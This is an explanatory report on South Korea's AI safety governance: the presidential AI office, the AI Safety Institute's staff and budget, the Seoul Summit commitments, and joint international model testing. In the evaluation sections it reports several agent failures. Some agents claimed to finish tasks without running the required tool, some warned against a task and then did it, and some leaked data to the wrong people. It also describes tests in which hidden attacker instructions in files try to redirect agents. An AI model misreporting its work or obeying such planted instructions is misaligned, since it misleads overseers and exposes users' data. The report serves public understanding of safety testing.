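# South Korea's presidential AI office and AI safety: the AI Safety Institute, the Seoul Summit's legacy and international cooperation

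## What did the AI Future Planning office inherit, and who decides on AI safety in Korea?

South Korean President Lee Jae-myung created the post of senior secretary for AI future planning in June 2025, within days of taking office. The secretary and their staff make up the presidential office's AI Future Planning office, which coordinates AI policy across the ministries. Its main task is to make Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. The government was already working on AI safety, the effort to find and prevent serious harm from AI systems through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Under Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk-yeol, Korea had co-hosted an international summit on AI safety and opened a public institute to test and research AI risks, and the National Assembly had passed a general AI law. Lee and the new office inherited this work but have a different emphasis.

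### The AI Seoul Summit

Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, half a year after the first such meeting, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. On the first day, the leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, together with the European Union, adopted the short *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government. It describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". The Bletchley summit had only safety in its name, but in Seoul the leaders listed safety with two other goals and ranked none of them first, so a government that puts most of its effort into innovation can still claim to be within the declaration's wording. The leaders were just as loose on institutions, supporting "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or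 expand AI safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant bodies without committing to found one by a given date.

Ministers from a wider group of countries met on the second day. The EU and 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, backed their statement (reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database, 2024).

The leaders also attached an annex on research, which the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The annex is more concrete and lists steps the signatories might take together: sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, monitoring harms and incidents, exchanging or jointly building evaluations (tests of a model for dangerous abilities, failures and weak safeguards), and setting up shared technical resources.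 The wording is permissive throughout, relying on phrases such as "may include" and "where appropriate". The annex closes with a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", and such a network started in November 2024 with Korea as a member.

Companies made the most specific promises. Sixteen agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It commits each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company will stay below them. If no safeguard can keep a model below its threshold, the company must not develop or deploy it. The commitments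 are voluntary, and the text provides for no sanctions or outside inspector.

Two of the sixteen, the internet company Naver and Samsung Electronics, are Korean. The UK government's announcement on the day listed them alongside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu. By February 2025, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed more organisations. The commitments give a role to each company's "home government", the government of the country where it is headquartered, which for Naver and Samsung is Korea's. Companies are to take input from that government on their thresholds, as appropriate, and to share details too sensitive to publish with it or a body it appoints. The summit therefore gave the Korean government a standing reason to ask two of the country's largest technology companies about their risk assessments, but no legal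 power to make them answer.

### The AI Safety Institute and the AI Basic Act

Yoon said at the summit's main session that Korea was working to set up its own AI Safety Institute (AISI) and would join the planned network, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. Within two days, Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, announced a plan to open it at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research body, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). In July, before the institute had a director, Nam Cheol-gi, then director of AI policy at the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry), told a National Assembly seminar that it would provide technical support for safety and would not be a regulator, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo*.

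That director was Kim Myung-joo, a computer scientist at Seoul Women's University who works on ethical and trustworthy AI. MLex's *South Korea appoints AI ethics expert to head AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that the government appointed him on 12 November 2024. The institute opened on 27 November in Pangyo, in Gyeonggi Province near Seoul. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024) described the opening as a follow-up to the summit.

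The institute is slightly older than the law that now underpins it. The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, which it passed on 26 December 2024 and which took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act both promotes and regulates AI. In CSET's English version, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), its purpose clause includes both protecting human rights and dignity and "strengthening national competitiveness". The Act places duties on businesses involved with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in fields such as health care, energy supply, hiring and lending.

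In the official table of contents from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the law's chapter on developing AI technology and industry has 17 articles, on subjects from training data to start-ups and data centres. The chapter on ethics and trustworthiness has ten, including Article 32, a duty to ensure AI safety. Counting articles is a crude measure, since one binding duty can matter more than a dozen promises of support. But the chapter on industry does show that the law already promoted industry under Yoon, before the AI Future Planning office existed.

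Article 12 of the Basic Act is devoted to the AISI. The OECD's summary, *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says the institute's purpose is to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* says the institute will also oversee assessments of safety and trust. "Oversee" is stronger than the ministry's wording in 2024, when Nam ruled out making the institute a regulator.

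### The office and its first secretary

Kang Hoon-sik, Lee's chief of staff, announced the AI Future Planning office at a briefing on 6 June 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *National Situation Room Expanded as Control Tower* reports that the office was to make Korea a top-three AI power, develop growth strategies, and deal with advanced technology, population and the climate crisis. Bizhankook's *President Lee Jae-myung Appoints Policy Chief Kim Yong-beom and Senior Secretaries* adds that it was to foster the AI industry. Neither account mentions AI safety. The briefing covered a whole reorganisation, and its few lines on this office are weak evidence of what the office would do, but they are a fair guide to what the government wanted the public to expect from it.

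The office's name is a little misleading because AI is only part of its job. Four secretaries work under the senior secretary: one for national AI policy, one for science and technology research, one for population policy, and one for climate, environment and energy. In *AI미래기획수석은 'AI 수석'만이 아니다*, the iNews24 columnist 정 (2026) complained that people had come to see the other three as existing for the sake of AI, and that the science ministry was behaving like a ministry of AI.

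On 15 June 2025 Lee appointed Ha Jung-woo, head of Naver's AI Innovation Center, as the first senior secretary. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Ha would answer to the president's chief of staff for policy, and described him as a vocal advocate of sovereign AI, the policy of building models and computing capacity at home to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. Ha wanted the state to buy AI chips and supply them to Korean companies, which would release their language models openly in return. He had made a similar case in July 2024, at the seminar where Nam spoke about the institute. There he called for a basic AI law and suggested that, if it took too long, the Assembly should first pass a separate law to promote the industry.

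Ha did come to the job with a background in safety, though. In January 2024 Naver set up a Future AI Center directly under its chief executive, with about 100 staff, to research AI safety and write the company's AI ethics policies. Ha led it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. He still held the post that December, when NAVER (2024) quoted him on the company's safety policies after an event at the UN in Geneva.

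Naver also kept the central promise of the Seoul commitments early. Its founder, Lee Hae-jin, spoke at the summit, where NAVER (2024) said it would publish a safety framework within a month. It did so on 17 June 2024. The framework covers two kinds of risk. The first is the "severe disempowerment of the human species", meaning that people lose influence over AI systems. To guard against this, Naver undertook to assess its most capable systems every three months, and whenever their capabilities grew more than sixfold. The second is misuse, for which Naver restricts special-purpose systems to qualified users and holds back any system that needs extensive safeguards until it has reduced the risk. The announcement does not mention Ha, so his part in the framework is unclear. He did run the unit responsible for safety at a company that had signed the commitments, but his public campaigning was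 for sovereign AI. Edaily reported that version 2.0 of the framework, from July 2026, shifts the focus from the capability and risk level of models to the services people use.

### Who does what

Formally the highest body is the National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs. Yoon launched its predecessor on 26 September 2024. The headline of the official account, the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024), promised a leap forward through AI, with the goal of joining the top three countries. Lee inherited that ambition along with the safety institute, and his government relaunched the committee in September 2025. The law firm Shin & Kim notes that the Basic Act requires a majority of private-sector members so that industry can drive policy. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in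 South Korea* reports that an amendment passed at the end of 2025 wrote the committee's new name into the Act and widened its mandate. Once the Act was in force, according to Digital Today, the committee went from an advisory body to a statutory one that deliberates on and coordinates AI policy as a whole.

The committee's action plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), shows most clearly how the parts fit together. The committee sets tasks and deadlines in 326 recommendations, and the ministries carry them out. The science ministry leads on 121, far more than any other ministry. The senior secretary influences the ministries through chairing a council of chief AI officers, one from each ministry at vice-ministerial rank, which discussed the plan in draft. The AISI is a research institute inside ETRI, not a ministry, so it has no officer of its own on that council and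 reaches the president through the science ministry.

None of the plan's twelve strategic areas has safety in its title, but some safety work is listed among the security tasks under computing infrastructure. By the end of 2026, the science ministry is to have a system for continuously checking Korea's own AI models and, with the privacy regulator, measures against AI agents that malfunction or exceed their permissions. The National Intelligence Service, the country's spy agency, is to build a standing red team for public-sector AI by mid-2027, in which outside experts and hackers attack systems to find their weaknesses. It also leads preparations against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI might bring about, though it can act on private-sector matters only when a ministry asks. In most countries with a safety institute, these threats are a core subject for the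 institute.

So no single body decides on AI safety. The committee can put it on the agenda and the AI Future Planning office can press the ministries, but the science ministry is responsible for most of the practical work. It oversees the AISI and drafts the decrees that turn the Basic Act into detailed rules, most recently in May 2026, as Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) records. ETRI hosts the institute. Whether safety gets attention at the top depends a good deal on who serves as senior secretary and as the committee's vice chair, and both posts were vacant for months in 2026.

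### The vacancy of 2026

Lee accepted Ha's resignation on 28 April 2026, less than a year after appointing him. The next day the ruling Democratic Party presented Ha as its candidate in a parliamentary by-election due in Busan on 3 June. Industry figures told Digital Today that they were bewildered and worried about unfinished projects, chiefly the state-backed Korean foundation model and the National AI Computing Center. The outlet reported no complaints about safety. The committee's vice chair, Lim Mun-yeong, who ran it day to day, also left that spring to stand for parliament.

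For about four months the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, a deputy prime minister and former head of LG's AI research institute, handled much of the coordination as well as the execution. On 30 August the presidential office filled both posts. It named Lee Hae-min, a member of parliament for the Rebuilding Korea Party and a former Google employee, as senior secretary, and brought Ha back as the committee's standing vice chair. According to 장 (2026) in ZDNet Korea's *"李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"*, the office is intended to coordinate ministries, the committee to work out long-term strategy with industry and academia, and the science ministry to execute. People in the industry warned that these roles would overlap if the committee got involved in the details of projects or the office in carrying them out. Lee Hae-min, who had worked on the AI Basic Act in the Assembly, spoke on taking the job of moving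 from declarations to execution, with results that citizens would notice.

The last change came in November, when Kim Woo-chang, the secretary for national AI policy, returned to academia on the 1st and Lee Ji-soo, a former Samsung Electronics executive who had worked on its Bixby voice assistant, took over on the 2nd. 문 (2026) observed in *靑, 신임 '국가AI정책비서관'에 이지수 전 삼성전자 상무 임명* that, with this appointment, everyone in charge of AI policy at the presidential office had come from a company.

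## What has become of the AI Safety Institute under the Lee government?

The AISI kept its first director, Kim Myung-joo, despite turnover among the people in charge of AI policy at the presidential office. Kim took the job under Yoon and was still running the institute as its second anniversary in November 2026 approached. By then it had tested dozens of models and begun to publish some of its findings. It is still very small and has no say over whether a company releases a model. A lawmaker from Lee's party wants to give it legal independence.

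### What an evaluation tests

The AI Safety Institute's website lists three offices: one for policy and external cooperation, one for evaluation, and a research lab. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) describes how the evaluation office's staff run a model themselves to test whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack, whether it gives out dangerous biological information, and whether a user can get round the developer's safeguards. These tests complement each other because the threat a model poses depends on both what it can do and how well its safeguards hold.

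The institute tests both Korean and foreign models. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026), an Electronic Times report on a visit to the institute, also lists national security and the behaviour of AI agents among the subjects tested. Agents use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

Language is one reason to test models in Korea. Kim told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that the same model can get different safety results in English and Korean, so a score from abroad does not establish how safe it is for Korean users. This is probably because developers have far more English text for training and testing their safeguards, which may miss a harmful request in Korean that they would detect in English. What counts as harmful is also an issue. In early 2025 Kim gave the example of a chatbot whose answers carry different social and cultural biases depending on the language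 of the question, which he thought could lead to disputes between countries, according to Asia Economy's *AI Safety Research Director*.

The institute has built its own Korean test data, and companies are developing tests too. 서 (2026), in *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개*, reported that the telecoms company KT and its partners had released 5,500 test items covering ten countries. The items check whether a model recognises each country's social norms and sensitivities, which a translated English test would mostly miss.

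Agents are harder to test than chatbots. An evaluator can test a chatbot by marking its answers to a fixed set of questions, but that shows little about what an agent will do once it has tools. To test an agent, the evaluator has to build a simulated environment and watch the agent work through a whole task. Kim gave the example of cyberattacks, where older tests set a model separate security puzzles and newer ones check whether it can find a weakness, get into the system and reach a target there.

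Such tests cost more because the tasks are long and evaluators have to run each one several times, since an agent may take a different route each time. In a hypothetical example, a test of 200 questions needs 200 replies from the model. A test of 200 tasks with 50 steps each, run five times, needs 50,000.

The extra effort reveals failures that a question-and-answer test would miss. In a joint test with Singapore, some agents reported finishing a job when they had not run the tool it required, according to ZDNet Korea. An evaluator who read only the final message would have marked those jobs as done.

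### The work so far

Kim's list of achievements in the November interview starts with safety evaluations for the science ministry's foundation model project, a competition in which Korean teams build their own large models. The institute also took part in assessments at Kakao, the internet company, and at the National Assembly before either put AI systems to use. Kim says the main change of the first two years is that Korea can now look for and fix weaknesses before a service starts, instead of only responding to accidents. The list does not include the "risk management system" that Asia Economy described in early 2025 as the institute's first mission, and which Kim said it would build with companies such as LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao.

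It is unclear how much the evaluations counted in the foundation model project. The ministry published its scoring for the second stage in August 2026, when SK Telecom, LG AI Research and Upstage advanced and Motif Technologies did not. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) reports that benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, the judgement of outside experts for 35 and users for 25. Safety was one of seven areas in a 15-point benchmark from the National Information Society Agency, another public body. If the seven areas had equal weight, safety was worth about two of the 100 points. The breakdown includes no score from the AISI, so the institute's findings had no visible part in deciding who advanced, though the ministry may have used them in other ways, such as making teams fix problems.

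For most of its existence the institute kept its test results confidential, as Kim said in early 2025 that it would. In May 2026 it published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list gave the names of the models and the subjects of the tests but no scores. The institute had tested between two and three models a month, which is fast for a small team, so many of the tests were probably closer to standard benchmark runs than to long investigations. The main exception to the secrecy was Kakao's model Kanana, which the institute tested with the Telecommunications Technology Association. The two bodies presented the test as the country's first AI safety evaluation.

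The policy changed on 15 June 2026, when the institute released its first report with detailed figures, from the joint test with Singapore. The report labelled the models A, B and C instead of naming them. Kim then told ZDNet Korea that the institute would publish as much as possible of its future evaluations unless the company concerned refused, and that it might still leave out some names. This is a real improvement, but companies whose models do badly have the most reason to refuse, so the published results will probably look better than the full set. By contrast, when the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated a model from the Chinese company Z.ai in July 2026, the public knew it was GLM-5.2.

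People in the industry suspected that the institute stayed silent because it found it awkward to reveal how far Korean models, including those in the ministry's project, were behind the leading foreign ones. That is speculation, but the institute is in a difficult position because the science ministry oversees it and also runs the project whose models it tests. On its website, the institute also promises to "actively support domestic AI companies" in becoming competitive and entering foreign markets.

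### What it cannot do

Kim said in November that the institute neither approves nor blocks model releases. It assesses the risks and provides evidence, and companies and the government then decide whether a model can be released or needs some functions restricted. The science ministry had likewise said before the opening that the institute would not be a regulator. The institute also needs the developer's agreement to test a model.

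Some members of the National Assembly want the state to have more power over the riskiest models. In *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, 안 (2026) counted nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would make businesses set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance. If the first bill passed, the AISI would be an obvious candidate to judge which models are dangerous enough to designate, though 안 mentions no such role for it.

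### Staff, computing and budget

The best figures on the institute's resources come from Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly's science and ICT committee, who obtained them from the science ministry and the institute in September 2026. The evaluation office had seven people, six to test models and one to work on law and standards. It had five servers with graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, and rented two of the servers from a private cloud company. The institute's 2026 budget was 8.9 billion won.

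Lee's office set these figures beside those of three other countries. The British staff numbers are those that the UK institute has made public.

| Country | Staff counted | Planned staff | Budget (won) | Budget as a multiple of Korea's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 6 technical evaluators | not given | 8.9 billion | 1 |
| UK | about 200, over 100 of them technical | not given | about 121.6 billion | about 14 |
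| US | 34 | 80 | about 23.2 billion | 2.6 |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, about 200 in the long term | over 80 billion | about 9 |

Korea has far fewer AI safety evaluators than Britain, but the published staff figures exaggerate the gap. The headline of Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) compares Britain's 200 with Korea's six, a ratio of 33 to 1. The 200 are the UK institute's entire staff, while the six are only part of one of the Korean institute's three offices. Counting only Britain's technical staff lowers the ratio to about 17 to 1, which is probably still too high because the Korean research lab must have technical staff who are not among the six. It is also unclear whether the figures of 34 for the US and 31 for Japan count only evaluators or all staff.

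The AISI's website gives no total headcount, but the budget suggests that it is well above six. With only six staff, a budget of 8.9 billion won would come to about 1.5 billion won per person, compared with about 0.6 billion at the UK institute, counting all 200 of its staff. Korea is unlikely to spend more than twice as much per person as Britain.

Budgets are therefore the fairer comparison, and the UK's is still about 14 times Korea's. Budgets are an imperfect measure too, partly because Japan reached its figure through a supplementary budget, which may not be repeated every year. As recently as January 2026, Japan's economy ministry (経済産業省) called its own institute's staff and budget weak and its safety work insufficient in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), much as Korean critics now describe Korea's institute. Japan's rise suggests that a government can close much of the gap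 quickly if it wants to. The American budget is less than three times Korea's, so Korea looks less of an outlier next to the US than next to the UK.

Computing power may be the tightest limit on some kinds of test. Lee's office argued that five servers are too few to test models with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) or models without safeguards. A rough calculation supports the claim about large models. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to load. A common type of server, with eight 80-gigabyte chips, has 640 gigabytes. A single copy would then need two of the five servers, and repeated agent tests would run slowly. 김 does not say which chips the institute has, so the actual number of servers needed may be higher or lower.

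The limit applies mainly to models that the institute has to run itself, such as those with published weights. Models that developers offer over the internet run on the developers' machines. The UK institute has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion, according to Lee's office.

Kim told 김 that Britain leads in evaluation and that Korea is building up its capacity to catch up. He wants specialist companies to take on separate fields, with the institute helping them to reach an international standard, because judging whether a model helps to make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from judging whether it makes teenagers addicted. Those companies would need trained people too. Park Ji-hwan, the head of Think for BL, says that Korea has public programmes to train people in AI, semiconductors and security but none for AI reliability. His company runs courses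 in AI reliability, so he has an interest in the matter.

The institute will probably get more money next year. The government's proposed 2027 budget includes 27.4 billion won for AI safety and trust, 36% more than in 2026, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). That covers evaluation, red-teaming, and work on deepfakes, ethics and impact assessments, but 박 does not give the institute's share. If the institute's budget also grew by 36%, it would be about 12 billion won, a tenth of the UK institute's current budget.

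### The argument over independence

Lee Jeong-heon thinks the institute's problems come partly from its being a unit of ETRI. That status limits its control over hiring and spending, which he argues makes it hard to recruit specialists and to evaluate models independently. He wants the Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent, with its own budget and power over appointments.

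The strongest argument for making the institute independent is hiring. Experienced evaluators could work for AI companies instead, and an institute that cannot create its own posts or set its own terms of employment will struggle to compete for them. A new legal form would also help with the conflict of interest in the foundation model project, but only if the science ministry no longer oversaw the institute or controlled its money.

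The foreign examples offer less support than they seem to. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the British one is part of the government. Both have more money and staff than the AISI, but neither is independent in Lee's sense. The government could also hire more evaluators and buy more servers for the AISI without moving it or changing the law. However, the British institute is closer to government than the AISI, which reaches ministers through a research institute with many other responsibilities.

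The government does not seem to have answered him, and ZDNet Korea again reported no official response in October. The science ministry could take up his proposal in its current review of the Basic Act. In late March 2026 it set up a study group of about 50 people, with panels for legal scholars, industry and civil society, to consider changes to the Act. A working group began drafting articles in September, and the ministry planned to pursue changes in the fourth quarter. Where opinions are sharply divided, the drafters may write alternative versions of an article. ZDNet Korea's account of their agenda mentions AI agents, robots and the main points of the bills already in the Assembly, but not the institute's status. None of the bills that 안 described in August would change that status either.

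On 6 November the government announced a framework for AI legislation that makes the Basic Act even more important. Seoul Shinmun reported that ministries are to use that Act and other existing laws first, and write separate laws only where there are gaps, as in defence and security. If the institute's status changes at all, it will therefore most likely be through an amendment to the Basic Act, as Lee proposes.

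### Who made the decisions

Very little of what has happened to the institute can be traced to the AI Future Planning office. In May 2024, a year before the office existed, Yoon's science minister decided to put the institute inside ETRI. The science ministry runs the foundation model project and decided how much of the scoring to publish. It is also in charge of revising the Basic Act, and it signed the 2026 cooperation agreements with Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The institute itself signed a similar agreement with OpenAI, and Kim announced the new policy on publishing results.

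The presidential office's clearest connection to the institute is indirect, through the senior secretary's council of AI officers, which discussed a draft of the action plan and its safety tasks. No account of the institute's staff, budget or legal status attributes a decision to the office. The office may still have had influence, because presidential staff often settle budgets with ministries in private. But the institute evidently did not need the office's direction to publish its list of models, change its disclosure policy and sign the agreement with OpenAI, since it did all three during the four-month vacancy in the senior secretary's post.

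### Plans for 2027

Kim wants the institute to do more about harm from products already in use. He worries most about agents, because a mistake by one person's agent can hurt somebody who has never used AI. He wants a human to approve any action that is hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money, and a second AI system to watch what agents do. After an accident, investigators would need the log of the agent's instructions and actions to tell whether the user or the system was at fault. He has proposed a procedure for obtaining such information when an accident abroad affects people in Korea.

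The institute has asked the government for a shielded test facility, cut off from outside networks, where a model could not damage other systems during a test. Korean companies would share the facility and use the institute's equipment and evaluation tools. The institute also plans a public AI safety portal, which will open in early 2027 at the earliest. People will be able to report dangerous incidents there, and the institute will give them information or refer them to the responsible agency.

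A smaller version of this started on 12 November 2026, when the science ministry and the institute launched a group of 80 citizens, the "AI safety keepers", who report errors and risks they come across. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its evaluations and research, and shares them with the companies concerned.

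## What part does Korea play in international AI safety cooperation?

Korea belongs to the international network of ten government AI safety bodies that grew out of the Seoul Summit. Most of its international work is joint research on how to test models, either with the whole network or with Singapore and Japan. In 2026, its AI Safety Institute and science ministry also signed agreements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. As publicly described, none of these agreements gives the institute the right to test a model before its release.

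### The network and its joint tests

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul Summit, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. Korea is one of its ten members, along with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy signed the summit's statement on safety science but did not join the network, while Kenya joined without signing. China is not a member.

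Members compare their methods and run tests together. The UK institute dates the first two joint tests to November 2024 and February 2025. Korea probably played little part in the first, since the AISI opened only days after the network's founding meeting in San Francisco. The second examined how well models' safeguards work in different languages. Its report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has chapters on nine languages, including Korean.

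The third test was about agents. The network published the results at its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Every member except the US took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity.

Participants in the Singapore-led part of the exercise took most of their tasks from public benchmarks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained an attacker's hidden instruction to send out private data. The participants wrote simulated tools so an agent could do no real damage, and translated 156 tasks from English into each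 of eight languages.

Singapore then ran two models on all the tasks. Two other models and human annotators judged the full record of each agent's actions. An agent passed if it refused a harmful request, ignored a hidden instruction, or finished an innocent task safely. The stronger model passed about 46% of the time on average and the weaker one about 23%. The judge models disagreed with the humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the language, so institutes that use models as judges to save staff time risk unreliable results.

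Korea helped check Singapore's marking of the English results, marked the Korean ones, and ran two experiments of its own. One varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The AISI tried eleven settings, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference in safety. This suggests that small differences in temperature will not spoil comparisons between institutes, though the AISI tested only one model. The other experiment compared larger and smaller models. The larger ones were generally safer, but in one family the larger model did worse on fraud. The AISI could not establish why, but the judges may have mislabelled some answers, or the larger model may have been better at carrying out the harmful tasks.

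Korea's most important finding was about language. The AISI compared the scores people gave to 239 pairs of results, each pair from the same task in English and Korean.

| | Passed in Korean | Failed in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in English | 62 | 50 |
| Failed in English | 9 | 118 |

The 50 and the 9 would be roughly equal if language made no difference, so the gap supports Kim Myung-joo's case for testing models in Korean. But the gap reflects more than danger, because translation errors sometimes broke the tools, and an agent also failed the test if it did not complete an innocent task. The AISI therefore recommended reporting refusals of harmful requests separately. It also found that some agents warned against a task and then carried it out.

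### From safety to measurement

In October 2025 Kim said that the leading institutes were shifting their focus from hypothetical threats from the models themselves to security risks from malicious use, as Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*. He added that cooperation in the network remained strong despite changes in US policy, and that the UK would take over as its leader and co-host a meeting in San Diego in December.

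At the San Diego meeting in early December, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten members stayed in the network. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, placed the new name among other decisions to drop the word "safety".

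The network's work changed less than its new name might suggest. The network had chosen fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity as the subjects of its third test months earlier. It has never had the power to enforce a limit on risk, and ten governments can agree more easily on how to measure a risk than on how much of it to accept. The change did remove a public statement of what the measurements were for.

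The members agreed on several principles in San Diego, which the UK institute set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state their objective before designing a test, report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat them, and give estimates of uncertainty. They should also take account of different languages and cultures, the area where Korea has contributed most. The members could not agree on how flexible report templates should be, or how much detail evaluators should withhold to avoid helping people misuse a model.

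The network met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, and completed its first joint guidance on best practice. The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full abilities. The UK institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also lists papers by Singapore, Canada and France on the questions left open in San Diego. Although the members met in Seoul, Korea is not listed as an author of these papers, which is consistent with its being a reliable participant that does not yet set the agenda.

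### Research with Singapore and Japan

Korea's closest research partner is Singapore. The two countries' AI safety institutes jointly tested AI agents, and the Singapore institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) first described the test in January. The full report followed in June, and half of its eight authors work at Korea's AISI.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) examined leaks that happen when nobody is attacking, whereas most research on data leaks deals with attackers who trick an agent into giving up secrets. It tested three agents on 12 ordinary office and personal tasks, such as preparing handover documents for new employees from their predecessors' files. The files might contain passwords or personal details that the new employee had no reason to see. Another model played the user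 and gave short answers, so the agent had to ask for what it needed.

The institutes scored each task on 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions about whether the agent did the job correctly and whether it handled the data safely. They scored the two separately because an agent that fails to send an email cannot leak data in it, and would look safe only because it was incompetent. When an agent did not get far enough to face a risk, they left the question about that risk out of its safety score and counted how often this happened.

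None of the three agents was both correct and safe on every task. Agents often completed a task but opened records they did not need or sent information to the wrong person. A company that chose an agent by how many tasks it completed would miss these safety failures.

Each institute built its own test environment, partly to find out whether the environment affected the findings. Kim told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that he wants other countries to recognise Korean safety results, so that companies need not repeat similar tests in each market. Other countries have little reason to accept Korean results unless different institutes reach similar findings when they test the same model.

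Cooperation with Japan is at an earlier stage. About 30 researchers and engineers from the Korean and Japanese AI safety institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The Korean side presented its policy research, evaluations and work on attacking models through images and sound as well as text. The Japanese side explained its project to build safety benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. Both want to know how models behave outside English, so they have much to compare. In its announcement, the Japanese institute mentioned no signed agreement or plan for joint work, and said the aim was to create a basis for continued exchange.

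### What the developers agreed to

On 16 June 2026, the science ministry announced the AISI's memorandum with OpenAI. According to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026), the memorandum covers sharing methods and benchmarks for high-risk uses, exchanging technical information to build evaluations that reflect the Korean language and society, and working on international standards. ZDNet Korea reports that the two will jointly test for safety and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), using the institute's Korean data. They still had to settle the details at a working-level meeting, according to IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026).

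The ministry stressed that Korea was the fourth country whose institute had such an agreement, after the US, the UK and Japan, but the agreements differ. The American institute's 2024 memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to new models before and after release, as Communications of the ACM reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. Public descriptions of Korea's memorandum don't mention access before release. The memorandum looks more like Japan's, which the Japanese institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) describes as an agreement to explore cooperation and exchange views.

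The science ministry and Google DeepMind are discussing safety frameworks and testing methods under an agreement from April 2026. The ministry reached an agreement with Anthropic in June, after Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at the India summit in February, according to Digital Today (2026). That agreement includes red-team tests of agents and sharing information on cyber threats. Anthropic (2026) says it will evaluate the safety of its models in Korean with the AISI and give up to 60 Korean academics access to Claude for research on subjects including safety. Neither agreement, as described, commits the company to giving the AISI access to models before release.

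### The problem of access

A developer that has not published a model's weights can decide who tests it and when. Kim told ZDNet Korea that companies do not let the institute in just because it wants to evaluate something, and that Korea needs to secure access through "diplomacy and institutions" while improving its skills. If the institute tests a model before release, the developer can still change the safeguards or delay the launch before millions of people may be using it.

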